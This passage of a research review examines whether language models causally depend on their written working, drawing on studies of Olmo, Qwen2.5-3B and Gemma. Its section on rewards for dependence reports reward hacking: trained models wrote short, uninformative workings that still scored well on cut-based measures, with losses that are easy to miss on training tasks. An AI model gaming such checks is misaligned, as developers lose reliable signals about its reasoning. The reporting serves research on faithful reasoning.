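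*Learning through Internalization* (2026) found that the method taught even one-layer models to track a state through a sequence of updates, such as repeated modular addition. Models trained on answers alone failed at this. A one-layer model cannot calculate the intermediate states one after another, so a model can absorb a written procedure without representing each of its steps internally. That may be one reason researchers have trouble finding a carry inside a model that adds well. The models that absorbed the procedure did much worse on unfamiliar inputs than models that wrote their steps.

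### Three stages of one model

The models in these experiments are small, and each learned one kind of task. Dalton compared Olmo's copies from three stages of ordinary training, which had learned from imitation (SFT), then from preferences (DPO), then from rewards for correct answers (Full). For each copy, he kept the sums on which it finished both a direct answer and a step-by-step solution:

| Model | Sums | Right without working | Right with working |
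|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 383 | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| DPO | 312 | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| Full | 291 | 86.9% | 93.1% |

Only Full's gain, 6.2 points, was statistically significant. Its working corrected 32 wrong answers and made 14 right answers wrong. SFT's working corrected 58 answers and made 39 right ones wrong, and DPO's made slightly more answers wrong than it corrected.

The rows cover different sums, because Full often failed to finish long ones. Dalton therefore compared SFT and Full again on the 290 sums that both had finished in both ways. SFT gained 2.4 points from its working and Full gained 6.2, but the 3.8-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.255). So the data show that working helps Full, but not that it helps Full more than SFT.

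The copies differed more clearly in the quality of their workings. Dalton took 77 sums for which all three copies had written a usable working and gave each working to each copy. As in the replay test, scores depended more on which working was given than on which copy read it, and all three copies scored higher with Full's workings than with SFT's or DPO's. Later training seems to have improved the workings the model wrote more than its ability to use a given working.

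Dalton also grouped the lines of each working by content and measured how much the model's later predictions changed when he hid a line. Hiding lines that added in a carry or split numbers into digits changed the predictions of DPO and Full more than those of SFT, while hiding lines that repeated the question or formatted the text had little effect on any of them. DPO thus became more sensitive to its carries without getting better totals from its working. On subtraction, DPO and Full were again more sensitive to most kinds of line, but the borrowing lines stood out less than the carry lines had.

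Dalton points out that the stages differ in training data and other settings as well as in method. Full had also been through the other two stages, so its advantage may come from the whole sequence rather than the rewards.

### Rewards for the answer alone

Rewards that depend only on the answer give a model no direct reason to use its working. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation with such rewards. They measured its dependence on the working by cutting the text after each token:

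```
CIR = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)
```

Here pₖ is the probability the model assigns to its final answer after reading the first k tokens of its working, and p_T is the same probability after all T tokens. JS measures how far apart these two probabilities are and is 0 when they are equal. A score near 0 means the model was about as sure of its answer at the start as at the end.

The score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and finished below 0.1 on 18. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks with low final scores, the researchers also trained the model to answer without reasoning, and its accuracy was similar or better. The model had probably learned to do these tasks internally while still writing text before its answers.

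Scores rose when a small amount of training on good worked solutions came before the rewards. Olmo's developers also trained it on worked solutions before rewarding its answers, which might help explain why Full's working was useful.

A high score doesn't always mean the model needed its working, though. Column addition would probably score high even for a model that can add without written working, because cutting the working short disrupts the answer, as it did for Dalton's models.

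### Rewards for depending on the working

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues then added the score to the reward. The model depended more on its working and was as accurate as when only its answers were rewarded. In *CRoS* (October 2026), Yu, Chen and colleagues studied what models write when trained with such rewards. They trained Google's Gemma 3 4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. None of the puzzles was column arithmetic.

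Two of the rewards relied on cutting the working short. One rewarded the model when its answer changed after the cut, and the other used the score of Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues. Both made the working shorter and emptier:

| Reward | Average length in tokens | Informative steps | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 1,890 | 52% | 41.8% |
| Plus: answer changes after a cut | 350 | 41% | 34.2% |
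| Plus: score based on cuts | 316 | 31% | 34.2% |

Another language model judged which steps were informative. It also judged that only 27% to 30% of the workings written under the two cutting rewards explicitly derived their answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the models exploited the test. If a working contains little that helps, the final answer is partly a guess, which is likely to change wherever the working is cut. The model then earns the reward for depending on its working, even though the working contains less of the calculation. Accuracy fell by only about two points on the puzzles the model had trained on, so a developer who checked only those could easily miss the damage.

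Rewarding a model when an inserted mistake changed its answer had a different side effect. A model that noticed and corrected the mistake received a lower reward, and the share of workings with signs of self-correction, such as the word "wait", fell from 18% to 12%. On a number puzzle, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%. A model trained this way would let a wrong carry change its answer more often, partly because it checked its work less.

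Yu, Chen and colleagues trained models with their own reward, which is higher when shuffling the lines of the working without changing their content makes the original answer less probable. The models' workings averaged 1,762 tokens, and 74% of the workings explicitly derived the answer. The models got 46.8% of the new puzzles right. They were also more likely to adopt a wrong answer suggested in the question, and less likely to decline questions that have no answer. The researchers suspect that a model that relies more on its working also carries more of its bad guesses through to the final answer.

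The shuffling test uses a frozen copy of the model from before the training, so it measures whether that copy depends on the order of the lines, not whether the trained model does. The test may also work poorly for column arithmetic, because a line such as "Tens: 6 + 3 + carry 1 = 10; write 0 and carry 1" means the same wherever it appears. A model could therefore use every written carry and still earn almost nothing from the shuffling reward.
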